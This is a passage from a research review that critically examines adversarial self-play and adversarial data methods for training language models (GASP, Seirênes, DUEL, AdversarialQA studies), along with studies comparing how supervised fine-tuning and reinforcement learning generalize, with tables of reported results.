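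The argument that the repair term is needed because successes are scarce also has a gap. If the average recovery rate of 12.4 per cent were spread evenly over problems, nearly every group of 64 would contain a success, which would be plenty of signal for GRPO to train on. Successes would be scarce only if they were concentrated in a few problems, or if the corruptions in training were much harder than GPT-5's. The repair term may have helped mainly by showing the model what a good repair looks like.

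### How far the recovery skill extends

Besides recovery, Li and colleagues tested performance on a held-out task. In MR-GSM8K, the model must find and explain the first wrong step in someone else's solution. The subject is familiar from training. MHPP applies the same task to programs, so the subject is new as well. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Problems already solved: before | Adversary only | Adversary and repairs | All problems: before | Adversary only | Adversary and repairs |
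|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from GPT-5's corruptions | 12.4 | 34.4 | 95.6 | 9.8 | 26.3 | 78.5 |
| First error in a mathematics solution | 12.1 | 15.8 | 87.4 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 43.7 |
| First error in a program | 8.4 | 11.2 | 82.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 16.9 |

The left half covers only problems that the model solved in all four attempts without corruption, the same filter as in training. This filter makes the skill appear to transfer better than it does in general. The gain in finding programming errors was 0.89 of the gain in recovery on these problems, but 0.20 on all problems. A model seems to have little chance of finding the mistake in a program that it can't write correctly itself.

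Neither ratio is strictly a retained gain, because Li and colleagues published no score for unseen problems corrupted by the trained model itself. GPT-5's corruptions may also have been fairly similar to those used in training. The paper includes only one prompt for writing corruptions, so GPT-5 probably followed the same instructions about editing numbers and equations. The partial solutions in the recovery test can also help the model, since they contain up to three quarters of a correct solution before the corruption. This may be why the small model scored 78.5 per cent with corrupted text but only 70.3 per cent on ordinary GSM8K problems.

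RUPBench tests a kind of perturbation not used in training, because it edits the question rather than the working. On all the perturbed GSM8K problems, the small model's score rose from 33.3 to 64.8 per cent, but only to 44.4 per cent without the repair term. The benchmark's everyday-knowledge questions, from CommonsenseQA, also differ from the training data in subject. On those it already answered reliably, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 19.8 to 94.7 per cent.

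The starting scores make these results hard to trust. CommonsenseQA has five options, so 19.8 per cent is what guessing would give, yet the model had answered these questions correctly four times out of four before a mild edit. Another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, started at 25.6 per cent on perturbed versions of the GSM8K problems it could reliably solve and at 39.2 per cent on perturbed versions of all of them. If both figures are right, it did better on the problems it couldn't reliably solve. Something besides the edits may have caused failures, such as responses being cut off before the answer. Li and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in training, which is short for models that reason at length, and any training under that cap might teach a model to finish in time. A copy trained with ordinary GRPO on unaltered problems would have tested this, but they didn't include one.

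They also checked what training had damaged, using unaltered questions from CommonsenseQA and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy fell most in the copy trained on GPT-5's repairs and fell little in the copy trained on its own. To measure how much each model had changed internally, they averaged its hidden states over a fixed set of questions, projected the averages onto two dimensions and measured how far the averages had moved. They moved further in the copy trained on GPT-5's repairs. There were too few copies to establish that this movement caused the loss of accuracy, but the result fits the earlier finding that imitating another model's answers can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

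Another test suggests the skill is narrow. When the trained models failed a GSM8K problem, Li and colleagues showed them their own wrong solution, told them it was wrong and asked for a correction. The small model corrected 6.1 per cent of these solutions, up from 0.2, and the largest corrected 10.7 per cent, up from 4.2. This test is harder than the others because it includes only problems the model had already failed to solve. But those are the errors a model makes in ordinary use, and a model that recovered from 95 per cent of inserted errors still corrected few of its own.

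### Separating the adversary from the repairs

An appendix to the GASP paper takes the method apart. The figures below are recovery rates, in per cent, on all GSM8K problems.

| Who writes the corruptions | Who writes the repairs | 1.5B model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 9.8 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| The model, trained to corrupt | Nobody | 26.3 | 28.5 | 34.4 |
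| The model, not trained to corrupt | The model | 30.8 | 33.2 | 40.2 |
| The model, trained to corrupt | GPT-5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5 | The model | 74.2 | 78.0 | 83.0 |
| The model, trained to corrupt | The model | 78.5 | 81.2 | 85.7 |

The repair term helped more than exposure to the adversary, but it wasn't enough without strong corruptions. The adversary and the repairs each added about 20 points to the small model's score when used alone, and nearly 70 when combined.

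However, the adversary may not need to adapt if it is strong from the start. GPT-5 received no training during the experiment and still did nearly as well as the adapting adversary. The same row gives the best evidence that the recovery skill extends to a new generator. The copy that practised on its own corruptions did slightly better against GPT-5 than the copy that practised on GPT-5's.

These figures are oddly regular. In twelve comparisons, covering all four models and four of the tests, the score with GPT-5's repairs is 1.35 times the score with no repairs, to the last published digit. In the table, for example, 26.3 becomes 35.5, 28.5 becomes 38.5 and 34.4 becomes 46.4. The scores with an untrained adversary are all between 14 and 18 per cent higher than those with no repairs. Separate training runs whose results vary by a point or two would not produce such consistent ratios, so some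 of the figures may not be direct measurements. At least one comparison does not fit the pattern (Qwen3-8B on perturbed GSM8K), and the paper offers no explanation. The breakdown therefore needs to be independently replicated before anyone relies on it, and the main results are also somewhat in doubt.

### Misleading hints

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, left the model's working alone and added a misleading hint to the question. The model first plays the adversary and writes two hints for a problem. It then attempts the problem eight times without a hint and eight times with each one. The adversary's reward is the drop in accuracy:

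reward for a hint = share solved without the hint − share solved with it

If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts without the hint but only three of eight with it, the adversary's reward is 0.5. If the hint helps the model, the reward is negative. When the model solves the problem only once in eight attempts without a hint, the reward can't exceed 0.125, so the adversary gains little from problems that are already too hard. GASP deals with such problems by discarding those the model can't reliably solve, which leaves fewer to train on.

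One of the published examples shows why the comparison needs several attempts. The task is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that keep their value when their digits are read in the base one above their largest digit. For example, 72 is read in base 8, where it equals 58, so it doesn't count. The correct answer is 279, made up of the nine single-digit numbers and the 270 longer numbers that contain a 9. The hint suggests that only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 will work. One attempt rejected the hint and reached 279. Another answered 271 because it counted every number with a 9 but left out 1 to 8. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues present the second attempt as a model following the hint, but the hint doesn't suggest that mistake, and the model could have made it without the hint.

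The solver trains with GRPO on its attempts both with and without hints. The attempts without hints maintain ordinary practice and make it possible to test whether practice with hints also improves accuracy when there are none. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of competition and university mathematics problems, all without hints. DAPO and Dr.GRPO are variants of GRPO, trained here on the same budget but without an adversary.

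| Model | Before training | DAPO | Dr.GRPO | Adaptive hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8 | 17.4 | – | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.8 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 56.7 | 60.1 | – | 63.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 4.3 to 5.9 of the 10.2 points that the 4-billion-parameter model gained. The rest is still sizeable, and extra computing doesn't seem to explain it. In a separate comparison, three copies trained for 40 hours on identical hardware. One made 8 clean attempts per problem, another made 24, and the third made 8 clean attempts and 16 with hints. The third reached the highest accuracy on the 2025 AIME, the competition used earlier to measure gains from targeted practice.

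Clean accuracy improved here, whereas in most of the earlier experiments training on altered inputs left it unchanged or lowered it. One reason may be that hints cause some attempts to fail on problems the model would otherwise always solve, which makes those problems useful to GRPO again. The improvement could then come largely from more practice at a useful level of difficulty, whether or not the model learned anything about misleading text.

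### Hints that change and hints that don't

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on fixed sets of hints written before training. The untrained model wrote one set and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the other. Both copies did better than a copy trained without hints, but worse than the copy trained with an adaptive adversary.

To see why, they measured how much the hints lowered the model's accuracy at each training step. The table gives the share of steps at which the drop exceeded 5 percentage points.

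| Source of hints | First half of training | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, fixed | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive adversary | 18.4% | 20.4% |

Unlike the fixed hints, the adaptive hints stayed effective as training went on. Wallace and colleagues found the same advantage when human writers worked against a retrained model.

The adaptive and fixed hints also differed in strength and repetition. The adaptive hints were already stronger in the first half of training, so their advantage could come from strength alone. The fixed hints were the same texts throughout, so the model could have memorised them without learning to resist new hints from the same source. A fairer comparison would have the untrained model write fresh hints at every step. Another useful control would freeze the final adversary and train a new copy of the model against it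 from the beginning. If that copy did as well, strong hints would be enough to explain the advantage.

Fresh material from a capable generator may provide most of the benefit of an adversary that learns, at least in short runs. GPT-5's success as a corrupter in GASP gives some reason to expect this. GPT-5 did not adapt, but it edited new solutions from the model in training, whereas the Gemini hints were old texts about the same problems. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained for about 200 steps in their main experiments. In a run roughly three times as long on the 7-billion-parameter model, the adaptive adversary was still lowering the model's accuracy at the end, so the training signal had not run out, but the model had not become immune to its own hints either.

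Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter adversary also hurt other models, lowering GPT-5.1's average accuracy from 39.6 to 35.7 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 78.4 to 73.2 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both. The hints typically begin with a sound step and then add an unjustified one, such as assuming a symmetry that the problem doesn't have. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the adversary's training without a comparison with hints from the untrained model or with harmless text of the same length.

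### Robustness beyond the hints

For tests further from training, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used MATH-Perturb, which rewrites competition problems so that the original method either still works (Simple) or no longer does (Hard). They also had Gemini 3 Flash add distracting text to three other question sets: GSMIR (grade-school word problems with irrelevant sentences) and altered versions of MMLU and of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions). The comparison models are three versions of Qwen3-4B that other researchers trained with *helpful* hints or guidance.

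| Test | Before training | Three models trained with help | Adaptive hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb-Simple, accuracy | 93.9 | 93.9 to 95.7 | 97.4 |
| MATH-Perturb-Hard, accuracy | 73.9 | 71.7 to 76.3 | 79.1 |
| GSMIR, accuracy lost to distraction | 2.96 | 3.57 to 7.39 | 3.05 |
| MMLU, accuracy lost to distraction | 9.39 | 7.54 to 9.12 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA, accuracy lost to distraction | 19.03 | 17.92 to 19.62 | 16.21 |
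| Average accuracy lost to distraction | 10.46 | 10.50 to 11.19 | 8.06 |

MATH-Perturb tests a held-out perturbation, because it changes the problem itself and adds no misleading text. The distraction tests use a new generator and a somewhat different perturbation, since they add irrelevant sentences instead of false arguments. MMLU and OpenBookQA also cover new subjects.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the adversary taught the model more than memorised templates and shallow shortcuts. Their robustness tests can't show whether this is true, because they include no DAPO or Dr.GRPO model. A model that has become better at mathematics will also do better on altered mathematics problems, and the size of the gain is consistent with that explanation. Training cut errors by about a fifth both on MATH-Perturb-Hard (from 26.1 to 20.9 per cent) and on the seven ordinary benchmarks (from 52.2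 to 42.0 per cent). If DAPO and Dr.GRPO had cut errors on the hard set at the same rate as on the ordinary benchmarks, they would have scored about 76 or 77 per cent on it, achieving roughly half of the 5.2-point gain.

A model that relied less on familiar methods should also lose fewer points when those methods stop working. The gap between the Simple and Hard versions shrank from 20.0 to 18.3 points, but the Simple score was already close to its maximum and had less room to rise than the Hard score.

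The 2026 AIME was held after the release of Qwen3-4B, so the model can't have seen the problems in its original training. Its accuracy rose from 56.8 to 70.8 per cent, compared with 62.2 for DAPO and 64.9 for Dr.GRPO. This rules out recall of particular answers, but the model may still rely on familiar types of problem, because the competition tests the same techniques as earlier ones.

The distraction tests are more informative in one respect, because the largest improvements came outside mathematics, where extra practice at mathematics should help least. The loss from distraction fell by nearly half on MMLU and by less on OpenBookQA. Surprisingly, it did not fall on GSMIR, the set closest to the training problems. The untrained model lost only 3 points there, so it had little room to improve, and learning to reject a wrong argument may not help a model ignore a true but irrelevant fact.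 These tests also lack an ordinary reinforcement-learning model for comparison, so even the MMLU result is only suggestive.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also note that the models trained with helpful hints lost more accuracy on average than the untrained model, and suggest that such training may make a model too trusting. The data hardly support that idea, because the average loss for two of the three models is within about 0.1 points of the untrained model's, and all three did better than the untrained model on MMLU.

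### Habits the adversary cannot drop

An adaptive adversary can change its wording and tricks, but not the rules that determine its reward. In GASP, the last passage before the model takes over always comes from a prompt that requires an error. In Seirênes, the adversary earns a positive reward only for hints that lower accuracy. A solver could therefore do well by distrusting that passage or hint without working out whether it is true. The text's position is a generator marker that adaptation cannot remove, because the training setup fixes it.

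Neither paper reports a test of whether the model wrongly rejects correct input. Such a test would check whether a model trained with GASP "repairs" correct steps in an *uncorrupted* partial solution, and whether one trained with Seirênes still uses a correct hint. Clean accuracy doesn't measure this, since ordinary problems come with neither partial solutions nor hints. The MR-GSM8K score counts how often the model finds and explains a real error, so it doesn't show how often the model reports errors in correct solutions either.

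As a remedy, an adversarial game could mix in sound passages and useful hints from a source that isn't rewarded for making the solver fail. The solver would then have to judge the text on its content. Chua and colleagues used the same remedy when they let the user's suggestion sometimes be right.

### Adversaries without known answers

Both methods take their problems from datasets with known answers, so the adversary can't win by changing what counts as correct. That protection is lost when the adversary also supplies the labels, as it does in *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which trains models that handle both pictures and text. One copy of a model writes a true statement about a picture and then changes it slightly to make it false, and a second copy judges both statements. The first copy gets a higher reward when the second is wrong, with a bonus for small changes.

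Nothing outside the game checks that the first statement is true or the second false. The writer can therefore earn a reward by calling a false statement true, and a judge that sees the picture correctly is then penalised. Such errors evidently didn't ruin the training, since average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 64.6 to 66.0 per cent. The largest gain, 2.1 points, was on ChartQA, which had also supplied training pictures. When the writer produced false statements without reference to the true ones, the ChartQA score fell from 85.5 to 82.7 per cent, below the untrained model's 83.4, so near-identical pairs evidently matter. But the study didn't test a writer that stayed fixed, so it doesn't show whether adaptation helped. Nor does it show whether the models became more robust, because the benchmarks contain ordinary questions.

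For text, *SAGE* describes a partial safeguard against impossible problems. One copy of a model sets a problem and predicts its solution, and it earns a reward only if its answer is right and its opponent's is wrong. In the programming version, running the code determines which answer is right, so the copy earns nothing for setting an impossible problem.

Correct labels still don't guarantee useful problems. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues had one model alternate between putting bugs into programs and fixing them, with automatic tests to confirm each fix. They point out that such tests can show that a fix is correct, but not that the bug is realistic. A bug can be hard to fix and still be unlike anything a programmer would write, and rewarding an adversary for difficulty doesn't steer it toward realistic bugs.

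One way to keep an adversary close to real problems is to give it some as targets. *GASP: Guided Asymmetric Self-Play For Coding LLMs* starts from real programming questions that the model can't solve. A teacher model writes an easier variant of a question, then a harder variant of that, moving back towards the original. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, this improved the share of problems solved at least once in 20 attempts by 2.5 per cent over self-play without such targets. It also led to solutions for some of the original hard questions.

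## Tests on other datasets and other tasks

A model can improve on the questions an adversary writes while getting worse on questions from other sources. To detect this, researchers need test questions that other people collected for other purposes. The most careful study of this kind is from 2021 and used models that are tiny by current standards, but it separated the effect of writing questions against a model from the effect of having more questions, which few later studies have done.

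### Question writers assigned at random

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. Each writer saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that a phrase from the text would answer. They were randomly assigned to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA (both language models from Google) or to write without a model. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and writers facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

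The researchers then matched the datasets passage by passage. If three questions about a passage had fooled BERT, one training set got those three. A second got three chosen at random from the passage's five adversarial questions, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and a third got three ordinary questions about the same passage. Each set had about 11,300 questions, so neither size nor subject can explain differences between them.

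The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer after training on each set. RoBERTa is a model that no writer had tried to fool. The original questions are 23,100 real Google queries from the Natural Questions collection. The last two columns are averages of the published scores. The 12 other datasets come from the 2019 MRQA competition and range from trivia to biomedical research.

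| Training questions | New BERT-fooling questions | Three earlier adversarial tests | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Ordinary | 42.9 | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial, chosen at random | 48.0 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Original + ordinary | 41.5 | 28.7 | 47.7 |
| Original + adversarial at random | 47.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
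| Original + those that fooled BERT | 49.5 | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Training on questions written to fool BERT, instead of ordinary ones, raised scores by 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points on the three earlier adversarial tests. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives the last two as 9.3 and 6.2.) But it lowered scores on 11 of the 12 other datasets. With ordinary training as the baseline, the retained gain was about 1.4 on the earlier adversarial tests and −0.9 on the other datasets. Training on questions written to fool ELECTRA had smaller effects, raising scores by an average of 5.1 points on the adversarial tests and lowering them by 2.3 elsewhere.

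The loss comes mainly from keeping only the successful attacks. Training on randomly chosen adversarial questions worked about as well on the adversarial tests as training on the questions that fooled BERT, but it lowered scores on the other datasets by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.9. Adding the questions that fooled BERT to the original ones lowered the average on the other datasets by 4.4 points, even though the model then had 50% more training questions. This matters for the training loop, which discards whatever the model gets right. Mondorf and colleagues likewise got better results from a random mixture of variants than from the hardest failures.

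A fresh copy of BERT gained even less from training on the questions that had fooled BERT. It answered 34.4 per cent of new questions of that kind correctly, compared with 33.6 per cent after training on ordinary questions, and it did worse on all 12 other datasets, by about 10 points on average. The questions that had fooled BERT helped it only when combined with the original ones. The combination raised its score on new questions of that kind to 39.9 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent when ordinary questions were added instead.

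### What people write to fool a model

Kaushik and colleagues found that writers trying to fool a model asked different kinds of questions. Among the 1,130 BERT-fooling questions set aside for checking, fewer began with "when" (50, compared with 148 of the ordinary questions) and "who" (159, compared with 220), and more began with "what" (587, compared with 416). BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers who noticed this asked about other things. A model trained on their questions gets less practice with dates and people, which could explain some of the losses on other datasets, although the study did not test this.

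The same explanation fits DROP, the one dataset where the questions that fooled BERT helped. DROP requires counting and arithmetic, and RoBERTa's score on it rose from 24.4 to 34.1. In samples of 100 questions, 11 of those that fooled BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 of the randomly chosen adversarial questions and 7 of the ordinary ones. DROP's question writers also tried to fool a model, so it is arguably a fourth adversarial test.

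Faulty questions may have contributed too. One that fooled BERT was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which asks two things although the answer must be a single phrase. A separate group of workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20 per cent of those checked failed. A writer could stay in the study with nearly one bad question in five. Bad questions are more likely to fool the model, so they would be more common in the set chosen for fooling it than in the random set. Checking every question in both sets would show how much of the gap between them is due to bad questions.

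As a remedy, Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving writers an existing question to edit, so that they have less freedom to choose the type of question. Most of the variants covered earlier were already made this way, by altering an existing problem. More rounds of writing may also help, as they did for Wallace and colleagues, but that study did not test on other datasets.

### A model as the question writer

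Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, tried to get more out of adversarial questions that people had already written. They started from AdversarialQA, which has 30,000 training questions that crowdworkers wrote to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. (The three earlier adversarial tests above come from the same project.) From these they generated many more:

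1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Have a model mark the phrases that could be answers.
3. Have BART, a model that generates text, write a question for each phrase. It had learned to do this from AdversarialQA and 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions.
4. Have six question-answering models answer the question. If at least five give the intended phrase, keep it as the answer. Otherwise, if at least two agree with each other, use their answer as the new label. If none agree, discard the question.

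The last step matters because the generator often wrote questions that didn't match the intended answer. For one passage about *Doctor Who*, the intended answer was Derek Jacobi, who played the Master rather than the Doctor. A version of the generator trained on questions that fooled BiDAF produced "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" In a check of 30 questions from each version, 93 per cent were valid when BART was trained on both ordinary and adversarial questions, but only 70 to 77 per cent were valid when it was trained on adversarial questions alone.

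The next table shows exact-match scores for RoBERTa after training on synthetic questions with different filters, and after training on human-written ones.

| Training questions | Number | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, unfiltered | 566,730 | 68.2 | 43.2 | 34.9 | 25.2 |
| Synthetic, all six models give the intended answer | 250,188 | 74.2 | 55.1 | 45.8 | 31.9 |
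| Synthetic, relabelled, with doubtful answer phrases removed | 380,785 | 75.1 | 56.5 | 47.9 | 36.0 |
| Written by people | 117,599 | 74.2 | 57.4 | 53.9 | 43.4 |

Filtering removed at least a third of the questions and still raised every score. Requiring all six models to give the intended answer is the safest rule, but it discards hard questions because models disagree on them. Relabelling recovers some of these, which is probably why it did better by 4.1 points on the RoBERTa-fooling test but only 0.9 on SQuAD. It also risks wrong labels, since two of the six models are enough to set a label and both may make the same mistake.

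For their final models, Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa first on synthetic questions and then on human-written ones. They also invited crowdworkers to fool the models live, assigning models at random and paying a 50-cent bonus for each confirmed failure. Each row below adds data to the row above. The first column averages the three AdversarialQA tests, and the second averages NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, none of which supplied training questions.

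| Training data | Adversarial tests | Five other datasets | Live questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 31.8 | 42.3 | 20.7% |
| + AdversarialQA | 52.0 | 47.1 | 17.6% |
| + 314,811 synthetic questions | 56.0 | 48.8 | 8.8% |
| + 1.5 million more, on new passages | 56.2 | 49.6 | 12.3% |

The first batch of synthetic questions added 3.9 points on the adversarial tests and 1.6 on the five other datasets, about 40% as much. The larger batch raised scores on most datasets, but the TriviaQA score fell from 62.3 to 58.1. On the other six MRQA datasets, the model trained on the most data averaged 6.9 points more than the one trained only on SQuAD. Three fifths of that gain came from DROP, a dataset created adversarially, where the score rose from 39.8 to 64.9.

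Gains on the fixed tests did not match gains on the live test. The human-written adversarial questions raised the average on the fixed adversarial tests by 20 points but barely reduced how often people fooled the model. The first batch of synthetic questions added only 4 points but halved the rate at which people fooled it. The second batch raised the fixed-test scores slightly but made the model easier to fool again. Live writers are a held-out source of questions and can also adapt to the model, so scores on stored adversarial questions may be a poor guide to how well a model would resist live writers.

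### Whether the two studies conflict

Kaushik and colleagues compared training on adversarial questions with training on an equal number of ordinary ones. Bartolo and colleagues compared their model with one trained on less data, so their gains on other datasets might have been just as large with 314,811 ordinary synthetic questions.

In a smaller experiment, Bartolo and colleagues did match the number of training questions and, as in the randomised study, adversarial-style questions helped on adversarial tests and hurt on ordinary ones. They trained RoBERTa separately on 87,598 synthetic questions from each of several generators. RoBERTa scored 23.2 per cent on the RoBERTa-fooling test and 65.5 on SQuAD with questions from the generator trained only on AdversarialQA, and 13.9 and 69.2 with questions from the generator trained only on ordinary questions. Questions from the generator trained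 on both gave the best SQuAD score, 71.9, but that generator had been trained on more examples than either of the others.

Adding human-written adversarial questions to ordinary ones raised the average on other datasets by 4.9 points in one study but lowered it by 4.4 in the randomised study. More than half of the rise came from Natural Questions, where the model trained only on SQuAD had started with a low score. The original model in the randomised study had trained on Natural Questions from the outset, so it did not start with that disadvantage. AdversarialQA's question writers also worked against three different models, so the weaknesses of any one model would have had less influence on the questions.

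### A new rule for a familiar task

Two influential studies from 2025 tested a wider range of tasks to see whether the training method affects what carries over. Neither trained models on adversarial variants, so they can't show whether a model that learns to resist distraction or corrupted working also resists them on other tasks. They do provide evidence about how fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems, by imitation or by reward, otherwise affects a model.

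In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open Meta model that handles text and pictures, on two tasks whose rules they could change. In the first, the model combines the values of four playing cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and a sentence in the prompt gave the new values. With a king, a six and two fours, for example, 10 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 24 works under the first rule. Under the second, the same sum gives 27, but 4 × (13 − 6) − 4 = 24 works. This resembles the second pan in the shrimp problem, because ignoring that sentence leads to the wrong answer.

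In the second task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". In other tests, the rules stayed the same but the pictures changed, from black cards to red ones or from New York to other cities.

All copies of the model began with some supervised fine-tuning. One then continued with it, while another switched to reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing. During reinforcement learning, a checker flagged wrong answers and the model could try again. The table gives success rates in per cent, except for the two tests with relative directions, which are scored by correct individual steps.

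| Changed condition in the test | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Relative directions, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Relative directions, streets as pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

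Supervised fine-tuning lowered every score and reinforcement learning raised every one, but the sizes of these changes are less certain. The three scores for new cities are 3/18, 2/18 and 14/18, which suggests the test had only 18 routes. The gains on the new card values were small and depended on the checker. With one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning improved the score on the text version by about half a point, compared with 6 points with ten attempts.

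The model could probably still reason about directions when its score fell from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent. A model that keeps answering "northeast" when the permitted answers are "left" and "right" will fail nearly every step, however well it understands the route. Every training prompt had stated the same rule about permitted answers, so the model could learn to ignore that part of the prompt. A generator that always puts its irrelevant sentence in the same place creates much the same problem.

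Reinforcement learning failed in every run that skipped the initial supervised fine-tuning, because the untuned model's outputs were so rambling that the checker could find no answer to reward. It also couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a copy of the model that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested models on subjects other than the one they were trained on. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open Alibaba model, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies imitated solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that reached the correct result. One of these copies learned from long reasoning and the other from short answers. The third copy learned from its own attempts with GRPO.

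The paper tests all the copies on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, programming, medicine and planning) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The averages below are calculated from the individual benchmark scores, because some of the published averages don't match those scores. For example, the paper reports an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning copy on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.

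| Average accuracy, in per cent | Before training | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning without planning | 36.6 | 37.5 | 35.7 | 46.2 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning had a retained gain of 0.80 on other reasoning tasks and 0.29 on tasks with little reasoning. Models trained by imitation with long reasoning had retained gains of 0.69 and −1.1, so they lost more on tasks with little reasoning than they gained in mathematics.

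The planning test inflates the first figure for both methods. Before training, the model scored 10.7 per cent on these multiple-choice questions, below what guessing would normally give, and every trained copy scored above 65 per cent. Most of that rise probably came from the model learning to give answers that the scoring program could read. Without the planning test, the retained gain on other reasoning was 0.36 for reinforcement learning and 0.04 for imitation with long reasoning.

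Format may also explain part of the damage. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual statements from invented ones, the copy that had imitated long reasoning scored 2.3 per cent. A model that had only forgotten facts should still get about 50 per cent by guessing, so this copy was more likely producing text that the scoring program didn't accept. When asked to write a resignation email, it inserted words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", as if it were solving a mathematics problem. That is a real fault in an assistant, but it could be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

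Huan and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how much training had changed each model. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every next token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of short answers. Shifts in the hidden states explain less. On tasks with little reasoning, the average hidden states moved 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation with long reasoning, although the models' scores were 32 points apart. Li and colleagues had used a similar measure.

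A survey of existing models gave the same general result. All nine listed models with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, as did one of the six with reinforcement learning. However, seven of the nine supervised models started from models already trained to follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose than the six with reinforcement learning, which all started from base models. The experiment with Qwen3-14B avoids this problem because every copy had the same starting point.

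### Objections to the comparison

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorisation to fixed training prompts. In its experiments, varying the instructions during supervised fine-tuning let models follow new versions of the rules without losing accuracy on the old ones. Including worked reasoning helped them with harder problems, such as five cards instead of four or larger grids in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. With both changes, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks. Varied wording had also helped in Chua and colleagues' consistency training.

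*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that, in the earlier comparisons, Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning and Huan and colleagues trained for only one and a half passes through the data. It also points out that many such studies measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it acquires new ones that generalise. A method could do well at one and badly at the other. The result for tasks with little reasoning mostly measures whether the model keeps old abilities, whereas the new card values test whether it has learned something it can apply under another rule.

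Others have tried to change supervised fine-tuning itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, trace its weakness to the way it weights tokens. Supervised fine-tuning raises log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example solution, and

gradient of log p = (1/p) × gradient of p

The factor 1/p is 2 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 100 for one with a probability of 0.01. Training therefore gives the most weight to the words the model was least likely to write, which may reflect style as easily as reasoning. Wu and colleagues cancel the factor by multiplying each token's loss by p, treated as a constant. They report better results than standard supervised fine-tuning on several difficult benchmarks in mathematics, programming and tasks with pictures. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead proposes filtering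 the training data to narrow the gap in generalization for models that handle both pictures and text.

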